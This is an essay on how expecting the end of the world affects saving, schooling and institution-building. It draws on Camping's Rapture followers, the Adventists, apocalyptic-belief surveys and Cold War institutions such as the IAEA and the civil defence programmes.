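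Someone who dies early usually leaves heirs, and the wish to provide for them can keep that person saving. Kværner's *What Can Shocks to Life Expectancy Reveal About Bequest Motives?* (2016) used Norwegian records of cancer diagnoses and wealth and found that couples tended to save more after a diagnosis. *Inheritance is an important motive for saving*, an article from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports that couples kept or increased their wealth whatever the patient's chances, while single parents reduced theirs, partly by passing it on. *How large are bequest motives?*, Kværner's study of 700,000 people, found that parents gave more to the next generation when the diagnosis was more severe.

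A couple who may lose one earner have a reason to save, like the person in the earlier example whose income may fall by half. But if the couple and all their heirs may die, they should borrow and spend. A threat to everyone should therefore reduce saving more than an equal threat to one person, which may even lead people to save more.

The Norwegian results may overstate how much heirs matter, because sick people also spend less on themselves. Netspar's *Giving with a warm hand*, a summary of Dutch research on people who died of a terminal illness, makes this point, arguing that they had less wealth because they gave it away rather than spent it. People also keep wealth for reasons other than care for heirs. Fella, Holm and Pugh (2024), in *Saving after Retirement and Preferences for Residual Wealth*, estimate that even Norwegian households without children strongly desire to leave wealth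 behind. If some of that desire comes from habit or a liking for security, a forecast that everyone will die should reduce saving by less than the simple calculation suggests.

The value of education depends less than the value of saving on whether heirs survive. Parents can leave their children a house but not a medical degree, so the degree loses most of its value to them when they die, whether or not anyone else survives. Estimates of how expecting an early death affects schooling should therefore apply to a general catastrophe better than estimates of how it affects saving.

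Uncertainty should weaken a forecast's effect on both. No test can show whether nuclear war or human extinction is coming in the way a blood test can show whether someone carries the Huntington's mutation, and anyone who would rather not believe a forecast can usually find an expert who rejects it. People who hear such forecasts are much like the untested people at risk of Huntington's, who lived as if they were healthy.

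HIV-negative people in Malawi did respond to a mere probability of dying early, but they had seen neighbours die of AIDS, so the danger was familiar. They were also responding to good news, the arrival of treatment, which people have no reason to avoid believing. A forecast of catastrophe is bad news about something nobody has experienced, so it should change plans less than an equal change in personal risk did in Malawi. The Huntington's estimate for education probably overstates the effect of a forecast for another reason, which is that early symptoms of the disease can make it harder to study.

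Even without these reductions, the effect on a whole country could be small. Suppose an 18-year-old would otherwise expect to live another 60 years but sees an even chance of annihilation within 55. Their remaining life expectancy falls by 30 percent, to about 42 years. At an elasticity of 1.0, they should be 30 percent less likely to go to college, a drop of about 15 percentage points if half of their classmates go. That is less than the 20 points assumed earlier for high-school seniors who came to expect annihilation, and even a 20-point drop among those students would have been too small to see in national enrolment figures.

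Some religious believers are more like people who test positive, because they are sure the end is coming and think they know the date.

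## Religious groups that expected the end of the world

The American radio preacher Harold Camping told listeners that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. On that day God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined earth until 21 October, when God would destroy it. Camping calculated the date from the Bible. He placed Noah's flood in 4990 BC and read God's seven-day warning to Noah as a forecast that the world would end 7,000 years after the flood, counting each day as a thousand years. Camping's network, Family Radio, had 164 stations and relays in the United States and spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in over 40 countries.

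Camping's followers expected money to be worthless after 21 May, to the saved and those left behind alike. Anyone who really believed this should have preferred a few dollars before that date to almost any sum after it. *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) describes a field experiment that tested whether the followers had this preference.

### Five dollars now or five hundred later

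On 8 and 15 May 2011, the researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible class in Alameda, California. They offered people leaving the class a choice between a $5 cheque they could cash immediately and a larger one they could cash four weeks later. From a list of 50 amounts between $1 and $500, participants circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. A coin toss decided whether their choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the 50 amounts at random. Participants who had circled that amount received it in four weeks, and the others received $5 at once. Nobody could gain by exaggerating under these rules, so the smallest amount a participant circled was the least they would accept to wait.

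That amount depends on people's patience as well as their beliefs. Let δ be the weight a person gives to money four weeks away, and p the chance that the world will still be there. The smallest acceptable amount v then satisfies

5 = δ × p × v

To find δ, the researchers made the same offer to members of a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they believe nobody can know the date. The median Adventist asked for at least $7, which puts δ at 5/7, within the usual range for laboratory studies. An equally patient follower of Camping who gave the Rapture an even chance would have asked for at least $14, and one who was 90 percent sure would have asked for at least $70.

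Of the 23 followers in the final sample, 22 circled nothing below $500, and the other circled nothing below $200. If those 22 were as patient as the Adventists, they were at least 98.6 percent sure that the Rapture would come. Most also said in the questionnaire that they were certain. The followers gave almost no weight to money they would receive after a date one or two weeks away, as people should in Growiec and Prettner's model when everyone knows the date of the end.

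They did not have to give up much money in the experiment, however. When a choice counted, someone who circled every amount above $5 could expect about $79. For half of the participants, the choice had a 50 percent chance of counting, so refusing the later money cost them about $37 on average. For the rest, the chance was 6 percent and the cost was less than $5. The two groups made similar choices. Augenblick and colleagues take this as a sign that people's faith did not depend on how much money it cost them, but they warn that the sample was small, and ethics rules kept them from offering larger sums. Someone might give up $37 to stay true to their faith but still not sell their house. Many press reports described followers who emptied their bank accounts or closed their businesses, and several participants told the researchers that they were making similar decisions, but nobody counted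 how many did so.

The participants were also unusually committed, since they had come to hear Camping in person. Only about 100 adults attended the class, while Family Radio reached listeners across the country. Many of them may have been more like the people who told Ipsos that the world would end in December 2012 and then carried on as usual.

### Why the followers were so certain

Augenblick and colleagues explain the followers' certainty with a model in which people choose what to believe. A person has 100 to divide between the present and a future that will bring either ordinary life or the Rapture. Going by the evidence alone, the person puts the chance of ordinary life at π. They can plan on that basis, or they can adopt complete faith in the Rapture. Faith earns them a reward R if the Rapture comes, because salvation depends on belief. But someone with complete faith saves nothing,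 and so has nothing to live on if the world continues. Faith is the better choice if

u(100) + (1 − π) × R ≥ u(100 − a) + π × u(a)

where u is the satisfaction from consumption and a is the amount that a sceptic would save. To use invented values, suppose that satisfaction is the square root of consumption and that salvation is worth as much as spending the whole 100 at once. Anyone who starts out giving the Rapture at least a 25 percent chance should then adopt complete faith. If salvation is worth ten times as much, a 4 percent chance is enough. Partial belief earns no reward, so the model predicts only full believers and sceptics, and very few participants in either group gave answers in between.

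The model resembles the one Oster and colleagues used for people at risk of Huntington's disease. In both, people hold a belief partly for the benefits it brings. People at risk of Huntington's benefited from believing they were healthy and so kept making long-term plans, whereas Camping's followers benefited from believing the world was about to end, which made such plans pointless. If both models are right, a forecast of catastrophe should affect people who hope to be saved more than people who expect only to die.

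### After 21 May

The researchers had promised anonymity and could not contact the participants again, so they read 1,538 messages on a public internet forum for believers, posted in the month before and the month after the date. The Rapture was supposed to follow the sunset around the world, starting near New Zealand. Two hours after it should have begun, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem instead. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the moderator had forgotten daylight saving time, which allowed another hour. Members kept proposing new dates, usually no more than a day ahead, until Camping announced on 23 May that an invisible, spiritual judgment had taken place.

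When the prediction failed, the believers kept their belief and moved the date by as little as possible, so their planning horizons did not immediately lengthen. The messages do not show whether people who had spent their savings began to save again.

### From the Millerites to ten thousand schools

The Seventh-day Adventists in the comparison group belong to a church that grew out of a similar failed prediction. In the early 1840s, the preacher William Miller convinced many Americans that Christ would return in 1843. When that did not happen, they moved the date to 21 March 1844 and then to 22 October. Many families took their children out of school while they waited.

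After October 1844, the believers who later founded the Seventh-day Adventist Church stopped setting dates but still expected Christ very soon. For years they were reluctant to plan ahead. They thought God had closed the door of salvation that October, which made missionary work pointless, and most saw no need for schools. In 1852 James White, one of the founders, complained that some parents were neglecting their children because Christ was coming so soon, and called this "a grievous error", according to a collection of early statements on education from Andrews University, an Adventist institution. In 1862 a member asked the church's newspaper whether people who believed in the immediate coming of the Lord should educate their children at all. White replied that Christ's approach was no reason to leave the mind unimproved, according to Adventist Faith's *In Search of Proper Education*.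 Ten years later, the church's president reported that plans for a church school distressed some members, who thought it would deny their faith.

The school opened anyway in June 1872, with 12 students. In 1874 the church founded its first college, in Battle Creek, Michigan, and sent its first official missionary abroad. The table shows what followed.

| Year | Adventist schools | Missionary workers abroad |
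|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 2 | 5 |
| 1890 | 16 | 56 |
| 1900 | 246 | 481 |
| 1930 | more than 2,000 | 8,479 |

The Seventh-day Adventist Church still teaches that Christ will return soon. It had 24.4 million members at the end of 2025, according to Adventist Atlas' *Seventh-day Adventist Church World Statistics for 2025*. The church's *Seventh-day Adventist World Church Statistics* now lists 10,381 schools and colleges with 2.3 million students, 244 hospitals, and 1,707 clinics.

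### How people who expect the end can invest for decades

Part of the explanation is that an event without a date can be likely in a lifetime but unlikely in any one year. The San Francisco Adventists put the chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetime at about 40 percent on average. If they had 35 years left to live, that works out to a chance of about 1.5 percent a year. At that rate, a six-year-old has an 82 percent chance of reaching 20 before Judgment Day, whereas a Millerite who was sure the world would end in October 1844 would have put that chance at zero. With odds of 82 percent, schooling is well worth paying for.

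But giving up a date was not enough to make believers plan further ahead. The Adventists had stopped setting dates long before 1862, when members were still debating whether to educate their children. People who expect Christ at any moment may put the chance of his return at 50 percent a year, in which case they will plan little further ahead than people who have a date.

Adventists also came to believe that they had work to finish before the end. The Gospel of Matthew says that the end will come after Christians have preached to all nations, and Adventists gradually concluded that this was their task. They gave up the idea of a closed door in the early 1850s, but in 1859 the Adventist writer Uriah Smith still suggested that they could reach every nation without leaving the United States, by preaching to one immigrant from each country. The church did not seriously consider sending missionaries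 abroad until the early 1870s. Foreign missions required preachers, printers and teachers who knew other languages, and someone had to train them. The calculation at the start, in which a hazard reduces the value of every later benefit, assumes that the catastrophe wipes the benefit out. For a believer, the benefits of this training outlast the world, because a soul that a missionary saves stays saved after Judgment Day. A near end therefore makes the work more urgent rather than less valuable, as long as the missionary has time to finish training and start preaching.

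If this explanation is right, the church should have built schools when it needed missionaries, and those schools should have trained people quickly. Schools and missions did grow together, especially in the 1890s, and the schools did offer quick training. In 1872 the school committee wanted to prepare young people "in the shortest, most thorough and practical way", and the first term lasted twelve weeks. By 1874, however, the church was also offering a five-year classical course and putting up a three-storey building for 400 students, both of which made sense for people who expected the world to last a good while longer.

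Other causes could have produced the same growth. American Protestants of many kinds were founding missionary colleges in the 1880s and 1890s, so the Adventists may have been following a general trend. Many Adventist parents wanted church schools mainly for an immediate benefit, protecting their children from what they saw as the bad influence of public schools. In Australia, where the law required children to attend school, parents had to choose between a church school and a state school. The expectation that Christ would return soon may also have faded. By 1874, thirty years had passed since the great disappointment, those who had lived through it were growing old, and the church needed younger leaders. Nobody polled members on how soon they expected Christ, so we cannot tell how much of the growth came from a new sense of duty and how much from a weaker sense of urgency.

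The Jehovah's Witnesses can be roughly compared with the Adventists. They also have roots in the Millerite movement, but their early leaders kept setting dates, including 1874, 1878 and 1881. The Witnesses feel at least as strong a duty to preach as the Adventists do, yet their leaders discouraged university education for most of the twentieth century, and they have built no comparable network of schools and hospitals. This suggests that a duty to preach does not lead to long-term investments when people think the end is very close. But the Witnesses preach mostly door to door, which takes little formal education, while the Adventists made health care part of their mission and so needed doctors and nurses. With only two churches to compare, we cannot tell which difference mattered more.

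The Adventist case is also stronger evidence about the church as an institution than about its members. The church employs almost 350,000 people and has reasons to keep its hospitals open whatever its members expect. Individual Adventists could plan their own finances only a short way ahead even if their church plans decades ahead.

### When a third of respondents expect the end

Most people who expect the end of the world do not belong to a movement of this kind. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,156 American adults, about four in ten said that humanity was living in the end times. In the main survey by Billet and colleagues, 28.9 percent agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so that figure is not a national estimate.

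Respondents also meant different things by "the end". Billet told DW that some meant human extinction, others the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others the physical destruction of the planet. Not all of these outcomes would make saving for retirement pointless.

Billet and colleagues developed a 25-item questionnaire that measures five dimensions of these beliefs. They then asked each respondent about one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Respondents rated how serious the risk was, how much of it they would tolerate and whether they would support extreme action against it. Felton (2026), in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End*, quotes the three actions: spending 10 percent of GDP on the risk, imposing martial law, and completely overthrowing the government and social order. The table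 combines results from Felton, Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) and StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026).

| Dimension | What it measures | Respondents with high scores |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived closeness | How soon the end will come | Saw risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
| Human cause | Whether people will bring it about | Saw risks as more severe and gave more support to extreme action |
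| Divine cause | Whether God or another supernatural force will bring it about | Gave less support to extreme action |
| Personal control | How much influence the respondent has over it | Tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |
| Emotional valence | Whether it will be good or bad | If they thought it good, tolerated more risk and gave more support to extreme action |

The beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the differences in how severe people thought the risks were, according to StudyFinds. The patterns remained after the researchers controlled for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories.

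UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* presents these results as a challenge to the idea that people who expect the end have shorter time horizons and care less about the future. Billet argues there that such people "care deeply", since those who thought the end was near supported more extreme action. The results are evidence against indifference, but weaker evidence about planning horizons. Someone who expects a catastrophe in ten years and helps to prevent it benefits within ten years, so a person with a short horizon could want urgent action against a near threat and still see no reason to save for a pension.

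Two of the three extreme actions, martial law and revolution, would also appeal to people who had stopped planning ahead. Both sacrifice institutions that took generations to build, and people who think those institutions have only a few years left lose little by overthrowing them. The third action, spending 10 percent of GDP on prevention, is an investment. People who thought the end would be good supported extreme action more than others did, a result that puzzled the researchers but may be partly explained if some of these people welcomed the upheaval itself. Separate results for the spending question would show whether people who expect a near end want to invest in prevention or only to break with the present order.

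Some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which could also explain part of the pattern. They would report a near end, severe risks and support for drastic measures together. According to StudyFinds, Muslim respondents had the highest average scores on all five dimensions, including both human and divine cause. This may partly reflect the same tendency, although the two beliefs are compatible, since a believer may think that God will act through human wrongdoing.

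### The Second Coming and climate policy

Barker and Bearce (2013) tested the shortened-horizon theory more directly in *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*. They distinguish the horizon people use for their own lives from the one they use for a community. For most people, they argue, the horizon for humankind is practically unlimited. Christians who expect the Second Coming think life on earth has an end date, so they have less reason to pay for benefits that may arrive after it. Climate policy is a good test because its benefits come long after its costs.

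In a 2007 American election survey, respondents who believed in the Second Coming were 12 percent less likely than others to agree strongly that global warming required immediate government action, according to Nature World News (2013). That estimate controls for demographics, party, ideology and distrust of the media. Without the last three controls, the gap was almost 20 percent.

The survey asked only whether Jesus would return to earth "someday", and 56 percent said yes. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?*, a hostile review, objects that nearly every orthodox Christian since the fourth century has believed this. Someone who expects Christ in the year 5000 would answer yes, but has no reason to ignore the climate of 2100. The objection is fair, but many believers expect Christ much sooner. About four in ten Americans believe Jesus will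 return by 2050, according to Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?*. If 56 percent expect him to return at all, roughly 70 percent of those believers would expect him by 2050.

Religion Dispatches raises a more serious problem, based on the writer's 14 months of interviews and focus groups with conservative Christians. The statement about global warming combined several claims: that warming is a problem, that government should deal with it, that action must be immediate and that the alternative is catastrophe. The Christians in the interviews distrusted government, which they blamed for taking prayer out of schools. People in all nine focus groups also thought scientists were predicting an apocalypse, which they rejected because they believed the Bible foretells how the world will end. Either attitude could make a believer disagree with the statement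 without shortening their planning horizon. The political controls removed about two-fifths of the original gap, and better measures of these attitudes might have removed more.

In the interviews, people who thought the end was near spoke differently about the environment from people who only thought it would come. Members of a small-town Pentecostal church, where the pastor preached that the signs of the last days were already visible, said that money for climate research was wasted because nobody could stop what was happening. Believers who did not think they were living in the last days almost always spoke of a duty to look after the earth. Most interviewees rejected the idea that expecting the end justified inaction, and pointed out that they kept bank accounts and sent their children to college.

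This is the same contrast as between Camping's followers and the Adventists, but a lack of perceived efficacy could also explain it, not just a short horizon. The Pentecostals said that research would not help. People who think that God has fixed the outcome will see prevention as useless even if they expect the world to last another century. This would also explain why belief in a divine cause was associated with less support for extreme action in Billet's survey, while belief in a near end was associated with more.

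Both surveys are correlational, so some other trait may have shaped both people's beliefs and their views on policy. They also measured only attitudes, not how much people were saving, whether they were training for a career or what they were building for their children. In the interviews, believers described bank accounts and college places, which come closer to showing beliefs through actions. However, the interviewer also noticed that those who spoke of caring for the earth did little for it beyond recycling.

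## Institutions built during the Cold War

The Adventist church kept building schools and hospitals while its members expected Christ to return soon. Governments also built institutions during the Cold War, when many Americans told pollsters that a world war was likely within ten years. Between 1957 and 1968, governments set up an international agency to inspect nuclear plants, the US Congress began to pay for scientific training on a large scale, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated treaties on nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons. If the chance of war were even in each decade, a treaty would have only slightly better than one chance in six of reaching its 25th year in peace, so officials who expected war would have had little reason to make such long-term commitments.

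Fear was only one possible reason these institutions were built. Officials also wanted to outdo the Soviet Union, tax revenues were rising with the economy, and some founders had been promoting their plans for years before anything alarmed the public.

### From the Baruch Plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency

In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed to abolish nuclear weapons. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the committee thought that inspection alone could not make nationally run nuclear plants safe. It wanted an international authority to own or operate every plant that could produce material for bombs. Once the authority was working, the United States would destroy its weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch took a version to the United Nations that June. Soviet negotiators wanted the Americans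 to disarm first, and the UN commission considering the plan gave up in 1948.

Each government seems to have feared the other more than it feared the bomb, so neither would give up an advantage first. A lack of fear does not explain the failure. Hiroshima had been bombed less than a year earlier, and American concern about another war was rising, according to *Public Expectations of War During the Cold War*, Mueller's study of some 200 polls.

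In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan, under which the nuclear powers would give part of their uranium and other bomb material to a new agency that would lend it out for peaceful purposes. He told the United Nations that this could begin without a worldwide inspection system, the issue that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. In October 1956, 81 countries adopted the agency's statute (Goldschmidt, 1977, *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* calls it an incredible feat to have agreed on all this in four years, while the world was split into hostile blocs.

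Governments had several reasons to join. Eisenhower opened his speech with a warning about hydrogen bombs, but he also promised electricity, medicine and better harvests. A country that wanted a reactor could sign up without giving much thought to nuclear war. American officials also expected nuclear technology to spread whatever they did, and preferred to set the rules.

Eisenhower's main idea failed. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The agency still grew, although Fischer writes in a separate article that in 1957 and for several years afterwards it "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

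| Year | Regular budget | Staff | Member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | $5.8 million | 465 | 71 |
| 1965 | $7.9 million | 648 | 91 |
| 1970 | $12.3 million | 1,081 | 101 |
| 1980 | $78.9 million | 1,597 | 108 |
| 1990 | $173.7 million | 2,175 | 111 |

Inflation and a weaker dollar account for much of the rise in the International Atomic Energy Agency's budget, so staff numbers are a better guide to its growth. The agency added 616 people in the 1960s, 516 in the 1970s and 578 in the 1980s. It grew at almost the same pace even though Americans were very afraid of nuclear war in the first years of this period, thought little about it for most of the 1970s and were afraid again in the early 1980s. The agency grew because more countries were building reactors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it the task of inspecting them.

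Alarm did matter at particular moments. Fischer observes that countries with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance when nuclear energy was doing well and gave it more to do when something went wrong. They strengthened its work on safety after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and its inspections after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991. In both cases they could act fairly quickly because the agency already existed and had trained staff.

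### Education and science after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That day Stewart McClure, clerk of the Senate's education committee, sent a memo to its chairman, Lister Hill. According to a Senate history page quoted by STS Infrastructures, McClure reminded Hill that the Senate had passed bills for federal education funding in each of the last three Congresses, but they had all died in the House. McClure suggested presenting the next one as a defence measure, and Hill and Representative Carl Elliott renamed their bill the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, Elliott's aide Mary Jolley remembered him saying after the launch, "This is our chance to do something."

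The act passed within a year and provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, rose from $40 million to $134 million in a year. In October 1958 Congress also turned an older aviation agency into NASA, which gave scientists the civilian space programme they had wanted, as Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* recounts.

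Hill and Elliott had wanted federal money for education long before Sputnik. The launch helped them overcome opponents of federal involvement in schools, so the law probably passed sooner than it otherwise would have.

The public may not have been especially frightened either. Participants in a 1958 discussion published by NASA thought that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where politicians took their cue from the newspapers. Mueller links rising expectations of war to events including the Hungarian and Suez crises of 1956 and the Berlin crisis of 1961, but not to Sputnik. American Heritage does report that Gallup soon found half of Americans thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but people can believe that without expecting to die.

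Rivalry and fear of annihilation call for different policies. In the *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, the U.S. Congress declared a "present emergency", but its remedy, education, would take a decade or more to work. If an engineer trains for four years and then works for forty, an even chance of annihilation within ten years would cut the present value of that career by about 70 percent at an ordinary discount rate of 3 percent. A legislator who expected such a war should have preferred bombers and shelters to fellowships. Congress seems to have been preparing for a contest that would last decades, which is a reason to plan further ahead.

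Economic and population growth would have expanded American education anyway. Baby boomers were filling the schools and began to reach college age in 1964. Other rich countries, from Sweden to Japan, expanded their universities in the same decade. Congress passed its larger education acts in 1965, when nuclear war had fallen well down the public's list of worries and President Johnson could present school funding as a way to fight poverty.

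### Treaties and the public's attention

Fear played a more direct part in the agreements of 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to send, decode and translate. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow, and this hotline opened at the end of August. It is weak evidence of a long planning horizon, because it cost little and could be useful in the next crisis, so people who expected war within two years would have wanted it as much as anyone else.

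The Partial Test Ban Treaty of the same summer prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) traces the campaign behind it mainly to fear of fallout. In 1955 radioactive rain fell on Chicago, and by 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in wheat and milk. Late that year, 77 percent of Americans wanted to continue the pause in testing then in force. Parents who worried about poisoned milk could still fully expect their children to grow up, so this fear did not require a belief in imminent catastrophe.

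Opposition to testing also weakened when relations with the Soviet Union became tense and grew when they improved. People were therefore less willing to restrain the arms race when war seemed closer, the opposite of what one would expect if fear of war drove the campaign. Under threat, many Americans apparently cared more about keeping up with the enemy.

After the Senate ratified the Limited Test Ban Treaty in September 1963, the antinuclear campaign collapsed. The Student Peace Union had drawn hundreds of delegates to its national conventions, but only 25 attended in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. In 1959, 64 percent of Americans had named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 percent, and war soon disappeared from the list of problems people named.

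The United States moved its nuclear tests underground in 1963 and carried out more tests in the next five years than in the previous five. Its engineers also developed missiles that could carry up to 16 separately aimed warheads. Boyer suggests that people stopped paying attention to nuclear weapons partly because treaties gave an impression of progress and underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television. He also points to publicity for nuclear power, which gave the atom a friendlier image, and to experts in closed institutes, who had made nuclear strategy too technical for most people to follow. Boyer accepts that the calm was partly rational, since the superpowers were getting on better. War may well have become less likely after 1963, although it would have killed more people.

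Expectations of war also rose and fell quickly. One poll was under way in late November 1950, when China entered the Korean War. The share of respondents who expected a world war within two years was 37 percent among those interviewed up to 27 November and 58 percent among those interviewed over the next five days. Mueller compared 160 poll results from 1947 to 1963 with front-page reports in the *New York Times*. Hostile acts in the two months before a poll predicted people's answers better than hostile acts over the previous year, and the highest peaks of anxiety soon passed. Families or governments that based their plans on these polls would have had to change them every few months.

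The polls are also a poor measure of how many people expected war. When one pollster in the 1940s added the option that there was "a fairly good chance to avoid it", fewer people predicted a war within 25 or 30 years than usually predicted one within ten.

Pollsters almost stopped asking about world war after 1963, but Mueller's study includes one later result. In the spring of 1976, when hardly anybody was campaigning against the bomb, 43 percent of Americans still expected a world war within ten years. In earlier polls, excluding those from the Korean War, the figure was usually between 51 and 57 percent, depending on education. Expectation of war had therefore fallen by about a fifth, much less than public attention to it, since the share who named war as the most urgent problem had dropped by three-quarters by 1965. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because respondents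 who name one problem as the most urgent must leave out others, and by 1965 those included civil rights and Vietnam. Even so, people could go on expecting a war long after they had stopped doing anything about it.

In late 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Powell shows that expectations of such a war were already declining and that the film did not reverse the trend.

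Governments negotiated their most ambitious nuclear agreement after the American public had lost interest. Ireland had proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. After France tested a bomb in 1960 and China tested one in 1964, American and Soviet officials found that they both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which served that aim, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In exchange, they received access to civilian technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

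The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was to run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. The limit came from bargaining with Italy and some other countries that did not want to give up nuclear weapons forever. In 1972 one arms-control analyst wrote that nobody believed the treaty would last long unless the superpowers began to disarm. They did not begin for many years, but in 1995 the members made the treaty permanent.

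### Why Americans did not build shelters

Shelters would have protected people for decades, and frightened citizens who thought they could survive a war had good reason to want them. But Congress never paid for more than a fraction of what presidents and their advisers proposed. Truman asked for about $1.5 billion for civil defence from 1951 to 1953 and received about a tenth. In 1957 a committee of experts urged Eisenhower to spend about $25 billion on shelters, and he declined.

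Kennedy came closest to a national civil defence programme. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Congress granted his request for $208 million, mostly to mark and stock basements in existing buildings as shelters. The government also distributed 35 million copies of a hastily written booklet on civil defence, after what Boyer calls a deluge of panicky requests. A year later Kennedy asked for $695 million, and Congress granted less than a fifth. By 1970 the yearly civil defence budget was around $70 million. In 1982, when fear of nuclear war was at its height, Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years, and Congress again refused most of the money.

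Households were no better prepared. Perhaps 200,000 American families had a shelter by the mid-1960s, fewer than one household in 250. If a family saw an even chance of war within ten years and thought a shelter would raise its chance of surviving the war from 50 to 60 percent, then building one would cut its estimated risk of dying in a war that decade from 25 to 20 percent. Most families who believed both figures would have paid for a shelter, which cost about as much as a used car, so most must have doubted either that war was that likely or that a shelter would help that much.

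Officials worried that people would doubt preparation could save them. In 1959 Eisenhower's civil defence director told the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a film in which fallout kills everyone on earth, was harmful because it left people feeling utterly hopeless and undermined efforts to prepare. People who were sure war was coming but thought nobody would survive it would have as little reason to build a shelter as people who didn't expect a war.

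A 1963 Swiss law required builders to put shelters in new houses, so families did not each have to decide whether they feared war enough to build one. Builders kept adding shelters even in years when few people were thinking about nuclear war, and the country eventually had shelter places for its entire population.

### Why governments could plan further ahead than citizens

Politicians can found institutions that last for generations without looking much beyond the next election. A senator who votes for student loans spends taxpayers' money and immediately gets credit from students, colleges and voters at home, whereas a family that saves for retirement gives up its own money and benefits only if its members live long enough.

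This may explain why Congress funded universities more generously than shelters. The National Defense Education Act helped people whether or not war came, as did the IAEA, which trained doctors and engineers in poorer countries. Shelters were useless in peacetime, so few people had a reason to defend their budget once the crisis had passed. The civil defence agency had staff, a legal mandate and regular funding requests, but these were not enough without people who benefited every year.

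Where such support existed, an organisation's rules protected it from changes in public mood. The Student Peace Union needed volunteers to turn up every year, and it ended when they stopped coming. The IAEA's statute had no end date, its members owed yearly dues, and its employees had careers to think about. David Fischer, who wrote the agency's history, helped to negotiate the statute from 1954, worked for the agency until 1981 and was still advising it in the 1990s. He is therefore a sympathetic witness, but also an example of an official whose career depended on the agency's survival.

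Officials may also have expected war later than the public did. On average in the polls that Mueller collected, 24 percent of people with only a grade-school education expected a world war within two years, compared with 8 percent of those who had been to college. Over ten years the figures were 57 and 51 percent. The polls did not survey officials separately, but most senior officials had been to college. If they thought like others with their education, they saw a serious danger but believed they had some years to act. Eisenhower, at least, sometimes thought that the United States might have to stay heavily armed for forty years, according to Fischer, which means he expected the country to survive.

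Private saving could therefore fall while government investment rose. Federal spending on research and development rose from about 1.3 percent of GDP in 1957 to nearly 1.9 percent in 1964. In Slemrod's regression, the largest swing in the Doomsday Clock changed private saving by 1.7 percent of private income, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. If Slemrod's estimate is right, the increase in federal research spending could have offset only about half of the private saving lost to fear, and the country as a whole would still have put less aside for the future.

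### Weapons, waste and unpaid dues

These examples favour institutions that survived. The Baruch Plan, Eisenhower's uranium bank and the American shelter programme all failed, and historians cannot count the plans that officials never proposed because they thought there would be no time to carry them out. The United States might also have built more institutions if it had not been afraid, but there is no such case to compare it with.

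Fear and rivalry led governments to spend far more on weapons than on institutions. While Eisenhower was president, the American nuclear arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet arsenal from about 50 to 1,700. In 1960 the United States spent some $48 billion on defence, roughly 8,000 times the IAEA's regular budget.

Heavy spending on weapons is compatible with a long planning horizon. Submarines and missiles take years to develop and can serve for decades, and believers in deterrence saw them as a way to prevent nuclear war. The treatment of nuclear waste is better evidence of short-sightedness. At Hanford in Washington state, where the United States made plutonium for its bombs, engineers put radioactive liquid into single-walled steel tanks meant to last about 20 years. Some began to leak in the 1950s, and the clean-up is still going on. The Soviet navy dumped waste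 from its nuclear ships in the Arctic. After the Cold War, governments asked the IAEA to assess the risks of the Arctic waste and the safety of old test sites in Central Asia and the Pacific.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, both created during the Cold War, are now in difficulty, although nuclear dangers are back in the news. Goodman (2026) reports in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the treaty's 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, and that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also failed over regional disputes. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as the year before. The agency had requested an increase of 3.8 percent a year to keep up with prices, but its 180 members refused.

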